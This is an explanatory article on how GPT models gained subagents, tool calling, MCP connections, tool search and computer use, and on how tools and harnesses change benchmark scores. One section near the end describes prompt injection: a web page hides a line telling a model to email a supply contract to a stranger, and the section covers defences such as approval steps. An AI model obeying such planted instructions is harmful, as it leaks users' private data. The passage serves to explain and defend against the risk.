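A subagent is another copy of a model, or a different model, that works on part of a task in its own context window. The main agent gives it instructions and gets back a result, often much shorter than the material the subagent read. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to divide work this way. Since October 16, 2026, GPT-6 Pro has also been able to run several agents in parallel within a chat, and users can open each agent's finished work.

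For the case file, the main agent could give 250 pages to each of eight subagents and ask for a list of every witness statement:

Each subagent reads: 250 pages × 400 tokens = 100,000 tokens
The main agent reads: 8 reports × 2,000 tokens = 16,000 tokens

Together, the subagents read every page, which a search would not do. Reading the file this way costs $6.40 with GPT-6.2 Astra, half as much as sending it in one request, because no request is long enough to trigger the surcharge for long prompts. It costs about 64 cents more for the subagents to write their reports and 13 cents more for the main agent to read them.

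The result depends on what the subagents put in their reports. One subagent may read that a witness saw a red truck, and another that the same witness saw no vehicles. If the first leaves the truck out because it seems unimportant, the main agent can't find the contradiction. A model with the full text in one window might find it.

OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may delegate to subagents less often than developers want, and recommends telling it when to do so. It also notes that messages between agents may contain grammar and spacing errors, and suggests asking the model to keep them readable for people.

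### Large jobs and small windows

OpenAI's finance team used Codex to review 24,771 K-1s, the US tax forms that report each partner's share of a partnership's income. OpenAI says the forms came to 71,637 pages and the work finished two weeks sooner than in the previous year. At 400 tokens per page, the forms held about 29 million tokens, or 105 times the input GPT-5.5 could take at once in Codex.

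In a case like this, the window no longer limits how much material a deployed system can work through. The average form was only three pages, or about 1,200 tokens, and would have fit even in GPT-3's window. The job was possible because the model could handle each form and a harness could repeat the process thousands of times. OpenAI gives no error rate, so the example shows that reviewing this many forms is practical, but not how accurate the review was.

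The tax forms were an easy case because the system could review most of them independently. In the lawyer's case file, any page might contradict any other, so there are about two million pairs of pages to compare. Search and subagents can check the pairs that someone has reason to suspect. A long window is most valuable for the remaining pairs, because the model can compare passages that nobody thought to look up together.

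## How did GPT models gain access to tools and outside services?

GPT models can only write text. They gained access to tools because OpenAI trained them to write requests in a fixed format and built software that carries out those requests. Developers first gained access to this feature in June 2023. By late 2026, the same method let GPT-6 Astra search the web, run commands, operate a browser and work with other companies' services.

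OpenAI kept adding tools after the context window stopped growing. GPT-4.1 brought the million-token window in April 2025, and seven of the ten built-in tools that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra reached the company's current API after that month.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the purchasing manager's company has its own program for looking up metal prices, and a developer wants the model to use it. The developer's application first sends the manager's question together with a description of the tool:

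```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_metal_price",
  "description": "Return the latest market price of a metal.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "metal": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["metal"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

A tool's description gives its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, software inserts this description into the system message in a syntax the model learned in training. The description therefore takes up room in the context window, and OpenAI bills it as input.

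The model reads the question and the description. If it needs the price, it writes a tool call instead of an answer:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "get_metal_price",
  "arguments": "{\"metal\":\"copper\"}"
}
```

The model's turn ends here. The application reads the call, runs the company's program and sends a second request. This request contains everything in the first, plus the model's call and its result, which share a `call_id` so that the model can match them. The result might be only a dozen tokens, such as `{"price": 11250, "unit": "USD per tonne"}`. The model then either writes another call, which repeats the process, or answers the manager, which ends it.

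The "strict" setting makes the call match the format in the tool's description. As the model writes, software blocks any token that would break the format, so the application never receives a call with a missing input. But a correctly formatted call can still contain the wrong input, such as "tin" when the user wanted the price of something else.

Each round of tool calls adds a request, so a task with ten calls in a row needs eleven requests. If the contract and instructions take up 17,000 tokens, OpenAI bills those tokens eleven times, mostly at the discounted rate for cached input. With built-in tools such as web search, OpenAI's servers run the calls and return a finished answer, so the developer doesn't have to handle each round.

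### How models learn to call tools

OpenAI's first well-known attempt to give a GPT model a tool was WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 from December 2021 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. It could write a small set of commands, such as those to search, open a link, scroll or quote a passage. People first answered questions with the same commands, and the model learned to imitate them. Other people then compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI used their choices to train a second model that scored new answers. This method needed thousands of human demonstrations for a single tool.

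Toolformer, which Meta researchers published in February 2023, learned mostly without them. The researchers gave a small open model a few examples of each tool and had it insert calls into ordinary text. In one sentence about a test that 400 of 1,400 people passed, the model added a call to a calculator just before the percentage. Software ran every call and kept only the useful ones. The test was whether the result made the following words easier to predict:

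prediction error without the result − prediction error with the result ≥ a set threshold

Here the calculator's answer, 0.29, makes "29%" much easier to predict, so the call stays in the text. The researchers then trained the model on this text, including the remaining calls. Toolformer learned when a tool helps, but it could not use one tool's result as the input to another, because the software had generated the calls for each tool separately.

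OpenAI trained the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to recognize when one of a developer's functions would help and to write the call as JSON, a common format for structured data. The context window included a description of how to use each function, so the model no longer had to know the tool in advance.

With o3, in April 2025, OpenAI began letting the model use tools while it reasoned, and trained it to do so through reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, and the choices that lead to good results become more likely, so nobody has to demonstrate the right sequence of steps. Those choices include whether to search, what to search for and what to do when a search fails. For a question about next summer's electricity demand, o3 could search for past figures, find that a year was missing, search again, and then run a short program to make a forecast.

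OpenAI has not published the details of this training, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement comes from it. A model's training still seems to affect which tools it uses well. OpenAI's *Tool search*, for instance, advises developers to group their tools because its models learned to search mainly for groups.

A model can also learn to use a tool and get access to it at different times. o3 could search the web in ChatGPT from its release, but in May 2025 the API's web search tool still didn't work with reasoning models out of the box, according to OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models*.

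### Tool releases since 2023

The table lists the main steps. Most of the dates for API features since 2024 come from OpenAI's *Changelog*. The date of the function calling announcement, June 13, 2023, comes from OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Date | Release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Other companies' services inside a chat |
| June 2023 | Function calling | Developers' own tools in the API |
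| November 2023 | Assistants API and GPT actions | Stored conversations with tools; outside services in custom GPTs |
| August 2024 | Structured Outputs | Calls that reliably match the tool's description |
| January 2025 | Operator | A separate ChatGPT product that controls a browser |
| March 2025 | Responses API | Built-in web search, file search and computer use |
| April 2025 | o3 | Tool calls within the reasoning |
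| May 2025 | MCP in the Responses API | Any service that follows the common standard |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Browser, command line and connected accounts in one agent |
| February 2026 | Hosted shell and skills | Commands on OpenAI's servers; reusable instructions |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Computer use in a general model; tool search |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Programmatic Tool Calling; several agents in one request |
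| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and the Agents API | Tool calls in the background; a managed harness |

ChatGPT plugins already used the same basic loop. A company such as Expedia or Instacart published a description of its service, ChatGPT put the description in the model's context window, and the model wrote requests to the service. GPT actions did the same for custom GPTs. For example, an action could look up a customer in a company's sales system or search a database of the company's documents.

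The Responses API combined two older interfaces, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils Responses API, open source Agents SDK*. One was Chat Completions, a simple interface for sending messages to a model. The other was the Assistants API, which had built-in tools but was more complicated to use. Most of OpenAI's later tools have appeared first in the Responses API, and GPT-6 Astra can call tools only there, so developers who use the model through Chat Completions have to do without them.

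Only some of these steps required a new model. Tool search works only with GPT-5.4 and later models, and background calls only with GPT-6 Astra and later ones. But MCP support, the hosted shell and the Agents API arrived between major releases, so developers could use them with a model they already had. OpenAI has expanded the Agents API since launching it on September 10, adding a browser on its own servers on September 29 and scheduled tasks on October 23.

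#### Computer use

Most software was built for people with a mouse and keyboard. Computer use lets a model work with a program that offers no other interface. The application sends a screenshot, and the model writes a call for an action, such as a click at a certain point. The application carries it out and returns a new screenshot. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.4 can also control a browser by writing code that carries out several steps at once.

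Until March 2026, developers needed a separate model for computer use. OpenAI's `computer-use-preview`, from March 2025, could click and type but was a poor choice for writing code or analyzing a contract. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with computer use built in, so one model could read a spreadsheet, fix a formula and enter the result on a website. The cheapest version, GPT-5.4 nano, had neither computer use nor tool search.

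Computer use depends heavily on how well the model interprets images of the screen. GPT-5.4 introduced a setting that keeps images of up to 10.24 million pixels at full resolution, and OpenAI saw more accurate clicks with it in early tests. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, including in computer use. Test results from the two models' first three days are probably too low.

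### MCP and connections to other services

In November 2024, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Before that, a company often had to write a separate connection for each AI product. Connecting five AI products to 100 services that way takes 500 connections. With a common standard, each product and each service needs to implement it only once, for a total of 105 implementations.

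A company offers its service through MCP by running an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and carries out calls to them. The harness gets the list from the server and puts the tool descriptions in the context window. When the model writes a call, the harness passes it to the server and returns the result, so the model uses these tools in the same way as any others.

OpenAI adopted MCP, its competitor's standard, in 2025. That May, the Responses API began letting developers connect MCP servers from companies such as Stripe, Shopify and PayPal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has upgraded the Responses API with remote MCP servers*. In August, OpenAI added connectors, its own MCP versions of popular services such as Dropbox and Google's apps, which at first could only read data. Since May 2026, business customers have also been able to connect servers inside their own networks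 without opening them to the public internet.

MCP makes tool access harder to track through OpenAI's releases. A software company can publish a server for its product at any time, and every model that supports MCP can then use it. The number of services available to a model therefore grows even when OpenAI changes nothing.

### GPT-6 Astra's ten built-in tools

OpenAI lists ten tools that GPT-6 Astra supports in the Responses API:

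| Tool | What it does | In the Responses API since |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Finds current information online | March 2025 |
| File search | Retrieves passages from uploaded files | March 2025 |
| Computer use | Controls a screen through clicks and typing | March 2025 |
| Code interpreter | Runs Python for calculations and data analysis | May 2025 |
| Image generation | Makes and edits images | May 2025 |
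| MCP | Connects outside services | May 2025 |
| Apply patch | Proposes changes to code files | November 2025 |
| Hosted shell | Runs commands in a container on OpenAI's servers | February 2026 |
| Skills | Loads instructions and files for a type of task | February 2026 |
| Tool search | Finds and loads other tools | March 2026 |

OpenAI doesn't run all of these tools, though they are often called hosted tools. With apply patch, the developer's software edits the files. Whoever runs an MCP server handles the calls to it. For computer use in the Responses API, the developer usually supplies the computer.

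The number of tools listed, ten, is also a poor measure of how much the model can do. MCP is one entry but can connect the model to hundreds of services, and the hosted shell can run almost any command-line program. Tool search counts as an entry too, though it only helps the model manage the other tools. The list omits Programmatic Tool Calling, which OpenAI confirms elsewhere that GPT-6 supports.

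### How tool search saves tokens

Tool descriptions add up, because the model receives them whether or not it uses the tools. Suppose a company connects 20 services with ten functions each, and each description takes 250 tokens:

20 services × 10 functions × 250 tokens = 50,000 tokens

That is about 5% of the input GPT-6 Astra accepts through the API, but 18% of the 272,000 input tokens it accepts in Codex. Having so many functions also makes it harder for the model to choose the right one. OpenAI suggests giving a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, and this company provides ten times that many.

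With tool search, the model at first sees only a name and a short description for each service. When it needs one, it writes a search call, and the software adds the full descriptions of the matching functions to the window. If each service's summary takes 50 tokens and the task requires one service, the total is much smaller:

20 summaries × 50 tokens + 10 functions × 250 tokens = 3,500 tokens

The software adds new tool descriptions at the end of the context window, so the cache for the earlier text stays usable. The model can therefore start using a new tool in the middle of a long session without processing the earlier text again.

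OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 with and without tool search on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a Scale AI test in which models use real MCP servers. All 36 servers were available in both cases. With tool search, the model used 47% fewer tokens in total and was just as accurate as when it received every tool description up front. The saving is smaller than in the example above, partly because the total also includes the model's reasoning and the tools' results.

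VentureBeat points out that the 47% reduction in tokens applies only to this setup. A developer with five tools would save very few tokens. The cost probably fell by less than 47%, because tool descriptions sit at the beginning of the prompt, where they are easy to cache, and GPT-5.4's cached input cost a tenth of the normal price. It is perhaps more surprising that accuracy stayed the same in this test when most of the tools were hidden, since OpenAI's advice implies that too many tools confuse a model.

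The method also introduces a new risk that the model will never find the function it needs because a service's summary is vague. OpenAI recommends clear summaries and fewer than ten functions per group.

### Keeping results out of the window

Tool results can take up even more room than descriptions. Suppose a retailer wants to know which of its 500 products will run out, and one function returns the stock of a product while another returns the orders for it. At 100 tokens per result, direct tool calls put this much text in the window:

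500 products × 2 results × 100 tokens = 100,000 tokens

The model needs almost none of it after subtracting one number from another. With Programmatic Tool Calling, which arrived with GPT-5.6, the model writes a short JavaScript program that makes the calls itself. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes the steps:

1. The model writes the program, and OpenAI runs it in an isolated environment on its servers.
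2. When the program reaches one of the developer's functions, it pauses, and the developer's application runs the function.
3. The result goes back to the program, which continues. It can make many calls at the same time.
4. The program passes on only its final output, such as a list of the eight products that will run out.

The window then holds the program and the list, perhaps 700 tokens in total. The intermediate results stay in the program's memory, which OpenAI clears when the program ends. The method also saves time because the model doesn't have to read each result before the next call.

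The program can't reach the internet, install other software or open files on its own. It can affect the outside world only by calling tools the developer has allowed. It also can't use tool search, so the model has to load any missing tools before the program starts.

Like the program that counted the lawyer's invoices, this one can go wrong without warning, for example if one function counts boxes and the other counts single items. A model that read the results directly might notice the mismatch. OpenAI therefore recommends direct calls when each result should influence the next step, as in research, and when an action needs a person's approval. It has published no figure for the average saving and advises developers to compare both methods on their own tasks.

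### Tool calls in the background

In the basic loop, the model waits for the result of each tool call before continuing. The delay hardly matters for a price lookup that takes half a second, but a large database search or a software test can take minutes.

GPT-6 Astra can keep working in the meantime. As OpenAI's *Async tool calling* explains, the developer marks a tool as asynchronous. The model writes the call and goes on to another part of the task, and the application delivers the result later under the original `call_id`. Suppose a task requires two 40-second lookups and 60 seconds of other work that doesn't depend on them:

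One after the other: 40 + 40 + 60 = 140 seconds
Both lookups at once, then the other work: 40 + 60 = 100 seconds
Both lookups in the background: 60 seconds

Models could already make several calls at once in 2023, so the new feature saves 40 of the 80 seconds. It saves no tokens.

The "tool" can also be a person. A model writing a report can ask whether the readers are executives or engineers, gather facts while it waits, and adapt the text when the answer arrives. The developer can add a separate tool that lets the model wait when it can't continue without a result. Otherwise, the model might guess the missing information, which OpenAI's sample instructions tell it never to do.

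Background calls work only for tools that the developer's own software runs, not for built-in ones such as web search. They also can't run from inside a program written for Programmatic Tool Calling, so a developer who wants the benefits of both methods has to divide the task between them.

### Tools that OpenAI withdrew

Several of these products lasted less than two years:

| Product | Available | Replacement |
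|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | March 2023 to April 2024 | Custom GPTs with actions |
| Operator | January to August 2025 | ChatGPT agent |
| Assistants API | November 2023 to August 2026 | Responses API |
| Reusable prompts | June 2025 to November 2026 | Instructions in the developer's own code |
| Agent Builder | October 2025 to November 2026 | Agents SDK or ChatGPT Workspace Agents |

The end dates for the last two are the shutdown dates that OpenAI announced in June 2026.

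Newer products usually did the same job with fewer steps. Plugin users had to choose up to three plugins before a chat, while the maker of a custom GPT could set up its instructions, files and outside services in advance. ChatGPT agent included Operator's browser and could also run code and write long reports.

OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* gives similar reasons for ending the Assistants API. A developer had to create an assistant, open a thread, start a run and keep checking whether it had finished. With the Responses API, the developer sends one request and gets the results back. Threads could store only messages, while their replacement also stores tool calls and their results. The guide advised developers to turn their assistants into reusable prompts. Almost three months before the Assistants API closed, OpenAI announced the end of those prompts too, so developers who had followed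 the advice had to move twice.

OpenAI now recommends that Enterprise customers use plugins in place of custom GPTs. Despite the name, these are a new product, different from the 2023 plugins that custom GPTs replaced. They connect ChatGPT to business software such as Power BI and Oracle Analytics, partly through its ability to use a browser. ChatGPT could still reach outside services after each of these changes, but software built on the older products stopped working.

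### Instructions hidden in tool results

Wider access also creates a security risk called prompt injection. Tool results enter the same window as the user's instructions, and a model can mistake one for the other. A web page about copper prices could contain a hidden line telling the model to email the supply contract to a stranger. A model that can only search couldn't do this, but one with access to the manager's email might. The danger grows with each tool that can read private data or send it elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It trains its models to resist such instructions and tells developers to require approval before any high-impact action. Since October 30, 2026, developers using the Agents API have been able to leave some of those approvals to a second model, which considers the purpose of the conversation and the risk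 of each request. People then don't have to approve every step, but the second model can also make mistakes.

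## How much does tool access add to what a model can do?

Adding tools raised the scores of recent GPT models by 1 to 16 points on three tests that OpenAI ran with and without tools. Gains were far larger when OpenAI also trained a model to use its tools well. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, a browsing tool raised GPT-4o's score from 0.6% to 1.9%, while a model trained to browse scored 51.5%.

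The harness can matter as much as a new model. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the test's standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. A published score depends on the model, its tools and its settings, so comparisons that change only one of these give the clearest evidence.

### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, which specialists in fields from mathematics to ancient languages wrote to be as hard as possible. BenchCAD covers computer-aided design, in which engineers describe parts as exact digital shapes. MMMU Pro has university-level multiple-choice questions about images such as charts and diagrams.

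The first row below comes from OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.4, and the other two come from its post for GPT-5.6. The last column shows how much the share of wrong answers fell.

| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 | 20% |
| BenchCAD (Python only) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.6% | 83.4% | 12.8 | 44% |
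| MMMU Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 84.6% | 1.6 | 9% |

The gain is smallest on MMMU Pro partly because the model already gets 83% right. But that can't be the whole reason, since tools also removed a much smaller share of its errors there. Tools probably help less because each question already includes the image the model needs, and the hard part is interpreting it, which a web search rarely helps with.

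Python suits design work much better than it suits Humanity's Last Exam. In design work, a model can calculate dimensions exactly, and it may be able to build a shape and measure it before answering. On the exam, a search can supply a missing fact and a program can do a long calculation, but many questions also need an idea that neither provides. OpenAI gives one score for all the tools together, so it isn't clear which of them helped. A model with a search tool might also find a question's published answer online, which would raise its score even if its research were no better.

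Tools seem to help more when a model uses more computing power. GPT-5.4 Pro, the version that OpenAI sells for the hardest problems, gained 16.0 points from tools on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 12.3 for the ordinary GPT-5.4. On BenchCAD, GPT-5.5 gained 11.4 points from Python, while three models from other developers gained about 25 points each. Those three scored lower without Python, at 27% to 38%, and may have relied on it more for calculations that GPT-5.5 could do unaided.

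The gain from tools can also be compared with the gain from newer releases. GPT-5.2 scored 45.5% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, while GPT-5.5, released four months later, scored 41.4% without them. On this test, tools raised the score more than the next two general releases did. The result is the opposite on BenchCAD, where GPT-5.5 scored 55.8% with Python and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.6% without it.

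Readers of launch posts can easily confuse scores achieved with tools and scores achieved without them. In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 95.9% on "BenchCAD" without mentioning Python. The same row lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.3%, almost exactly its July score with Python, so Astra almost certainly had the tool too. If so, Astra improved on Sol by 12.6 points, about half the 25.3-point gap between Astra's score and Sol's 70.6% without Python.

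These comparisons also leave out the tasks for which tools matter most, because a model can't attempt those tasks without tools. For example, a model that can't see or control a computer would score zero on a test of computer use.

### Training a model to browse

OpenAI introduced BrowseComp in April 2025, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The writers created each question by starting from an obscure fact and working backward. A question might ask for a research paper and give only the conference, a range of years and the universities two of its authors attended. Checking one candidate takes a few searches, but finding the right one could mean going through thousands of papers.

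OpenAI's paper on the test reported these results:

| Model | Browsing | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 1.9% |
| o1 | no | 9.9% |
| Deep research | yes | 51.5% |

Browsing added 1.3 points to GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o could search, but when the first results were useless, it didn't keep searching in a sensible order. o1, which reasons before answering, scored five times as high from memory alone as GPT-4o did with browsing. Deep research could both reason and browse, and OpenAI had trained it on tasks like these.

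The jump from GPT-4o's 1.9% to deep research's 51.5% can't be attributed to browsing training alone, because deep research also used a stronger model and could spend much longer on each question. The same model without that training, given the same tool and time, would have been a better comparison.

Later general-purpose models no longer needed a separate research product to do well. The table also includes tests of computer use and office work. A dash means OpenAI's launch posts give no comparable score.

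| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BrowseComp | 65.8% | 82.7% | 84.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 47.3% | 75.0% | 78.7% | – | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 | – | – | 47.5% | 62.6% | – |
| Toolathlon | 46% | 54.6% | 55.6% | 58.0% | – |
| AutomationBench | – | – | 12.9% | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Scores on BrowseComp rose from 65.8% for GPT-5.2 to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. All these models could search the web, so tool access alone doesn't explain the gain. Cheaper models also got better at searching. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 83.3% in July 2026, slightly more than GPT-5.4 had in March, at less than half the price per token.

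However, the search tool was not identical in the two tests. OpenAI blocks websites that contain BrowseComp answers, and it used a longer blocklist for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2, which should lower GPT-5.4's score if it removes more leaked answers. The search system and the web had also changed between the tests, which could have raised the score. OpenAI used ChatGPT's search tool, so developers who use the API's version may get somewhat different results.

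### Computer use and office work

OSWorld-Verified gives a model a desktop computer and tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, above the human score of 72.4%, but the human score comes from the paper on the original OSWorld, so the people and the model didn't take exactly the same test.

By the time GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI was using OSWorld 2.0, which is much harder than the original. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on the older test and 47.5% on the newer one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.6% on the newer test, a gain of 15 points that would look like a decline if compared with GPT-5.5's score on the older one.

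OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on an August 2026 version of the newer test, which runs without internet access and gives credit for partly finished tasks. Astra scored 72.6% on that version and Sol scored 65.7%. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's 62.6% on the earlier version would overstate the improvement by about 3 points, because Sol's own score rose by that much when the test changed. OpenAI estimated from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

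Part of Astra's advantage probably comes from better vision, because a model that clicks in the wrong place can fail a task it has planned correctly. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate the right item on a crowded screen, Astra scored 92.7% and Sol 76.9%, both without tools.

Toolathlon tests longer jobs across real software. In one example, an agent extracts students' assignments from email attachments, uploads and grades them, and records the results in a spreadsheet. Scores have risen slowly, by about 12 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Such jobs have many steps, and one wrong upload can spoil the result.

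AutomationBench, a test of automating business tasks, shows the opposite pattern. The score rose by 5 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then by 23 points to GPT-6 Astra, though even Astra failed more than half of the tasks. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", which fits a sudden jump on this kind of test. Anthropic's models also improved, from 17.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1.

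Small score differences between posts deserve little weight, because the same model's score can change from one post to the next. GPT-5.4 scored 67.2% on MCP Atlas in March and 70.6% in April, after Scale AI updated the test. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can demonstrate security flaws in complex software, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 71.2% in July and 79.1% in September.

### Image resolution, reasoning and parallel agents

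Some settings have changed scores more than a new release did. GPT-5.3-Codex originally scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified. With an API option that keeps screenshots at their original resolution, it scored 74.0%, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.4's advantage then looks very different:

Original score: 75.0 − 64.7 = 10.3 points
Score with full-resolution images: 75.0 − 74.0 = 1.0 point

Shrinking an image makes small buttons hard to see. At the next setting down, a screenshot 3,840 pixels wide shrinks to 2,048 pixels, and a 16-pixel icon to about 8.5. The model had the same weights and the same control of the mouse in both runs. OpenAI published no new score for GPT-5.2, so some of the 28-point gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 may also have come from clearer images.

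Reasoning made an even larger difference on Tau2-bench Telecom. In this test, the model acts as a phone company's customer service agent and uses tools to solve a problem while talking to a simulated customer, who can also take actions. GPT-5.4 scored 64.3% with reasoning off and 98.9% with it on. It could use tools in both cases, but with reasoning it could work out which tool to use next and what the last result meant.

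Models also improved on this test without reasoning. GPT-4.1 scored 43.6%, GPT-5.2 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 64.3%. The wording of the prompt can also affect scores. In April, OpenAI reported a score of 92.8% for GPT-5.4 with the test's original prompts, about 6 points lower than in March, when OpenAI had probably used adjusted prompts.

Running several agents at once brought smaller gains. GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting divides a task among four agents by default. OpenAI compared it with a single agent on three tests, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer version of the command-line test:

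| Test | One agent | Four agents | Fall in errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

The agents finished sooner but used more tokens in total. On SEC-Bench Pro, the 3-point gain is less than half the unexplained change in Sol's score between July and September. Parallel agents make more sense when speed matters or when a task has independent parts.

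### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

The score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. A model that finishes a game after much trial and error therefore scores lower than one that learns quickly.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses the foundation now uses to run its test. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can write notes and choose which to carry forward, but the harness discards its hidden reasoning between requests. The adapted harness keeps that reasoning and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. It gives the model neither the rules nor a program for solving the games.

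OpenAI had already tried both changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness, which deleted its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both changes, Sol scored 38.3% and used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

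ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra at every reasoning level. The table gives the scores, the gap between them in points, and the total cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Gap | Standard cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
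| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score from each harness. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at "max" to more than 80 at "low". In the adapted harness, effort hardly affects the score. Less effort didn't save money, probably because a model that understands the game less well needs more moves to finish it.

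The bottom row is the most puzzling because the adapted harness raised the model's score by 61.5 points even with reasoning turned off, when there should be little hidden reasoning to keep. This suggests that the handling of the conversation history also matters a great deal. ARC Prize doesn't report what happens when only one of the two settings changes.

The gap between the two harnesses persists in the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6 by 7.6 points with the standard harness but had almost no room to improve with the adapted one.

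#### How much came from the model

GPT-6 Astra's launch table lists 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the two models ran in different harnesses. The objection is correct, and OpenAI mentions the changed settings only in a footnote. But the headline goes too far, as the scores on ARC Prize's hidden games show:

New model, standard harness: 62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points
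Adapted harness, same model: 99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points

Changing the harness first gives a different split. That change raised Sol's score on the public games by 25 points, which would leave roughly 67 of the 92 points for the new model. This split is rough because the public games are easier than the hidden ones. In both splits, the model accounts for more of the increase than the harness does.

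ARC Prize defended the standard harness when OpenAI published its results for Sol, telling The Decoder that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Since Astra, it has reported both the standard and adapted scores. The standard score is better for comparing companies, while the adapted score is closer to what customers get from ChatGPT and Codex, which use both settings.

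#### Letting the model write programs

Neither of these harnesses lets the model run code. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third one, PRO-LONG, which does. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a route, then added others that handled combat, predicted the guards' patrols and checked those predictions against the game. ARC Prize considers such results the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers could not run code.

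Code can make up for a much weaker model. ARC Prize gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, for work up to June 30, 2026, to Tufa Labs, whose entry used a small open model that played each game by writing and running Python. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs later won the final competition with 72.56%. The winning system can run offline. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score is slightly lower, although the two systems may not have been tested on the same hidden games.

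### Gains measured in training compute

Score gains on different tests are hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was probably the first systematic attempt to put them on one scale. Davidson and colleagues asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the tool or other addition. If a model with a browser does as well as a model without one that was trained with five times the compute, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

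The gain from tool access can be estimated by comparing a model that uses tools with models trained with more compute. Toolformer had 6.7 billion weights and could use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it did better than GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with seven times its compute.

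The researchers applied the method to published results for many techniques, including these:

| Technique | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training) | Running cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toolformer | Facts, arithmetic and dates | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT | Factual questions | over 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt | Many tests | over 9 | none | 10 times |
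| LATS, an agent that tries several solutions | Short programming problems | over 10 | none | about 80 times |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. The one-time costs are tiny compared with the cost of training a new model, because a developer only has to teach an existing model to use the tool. The agent needed no training but cost about 80 times as much to run.

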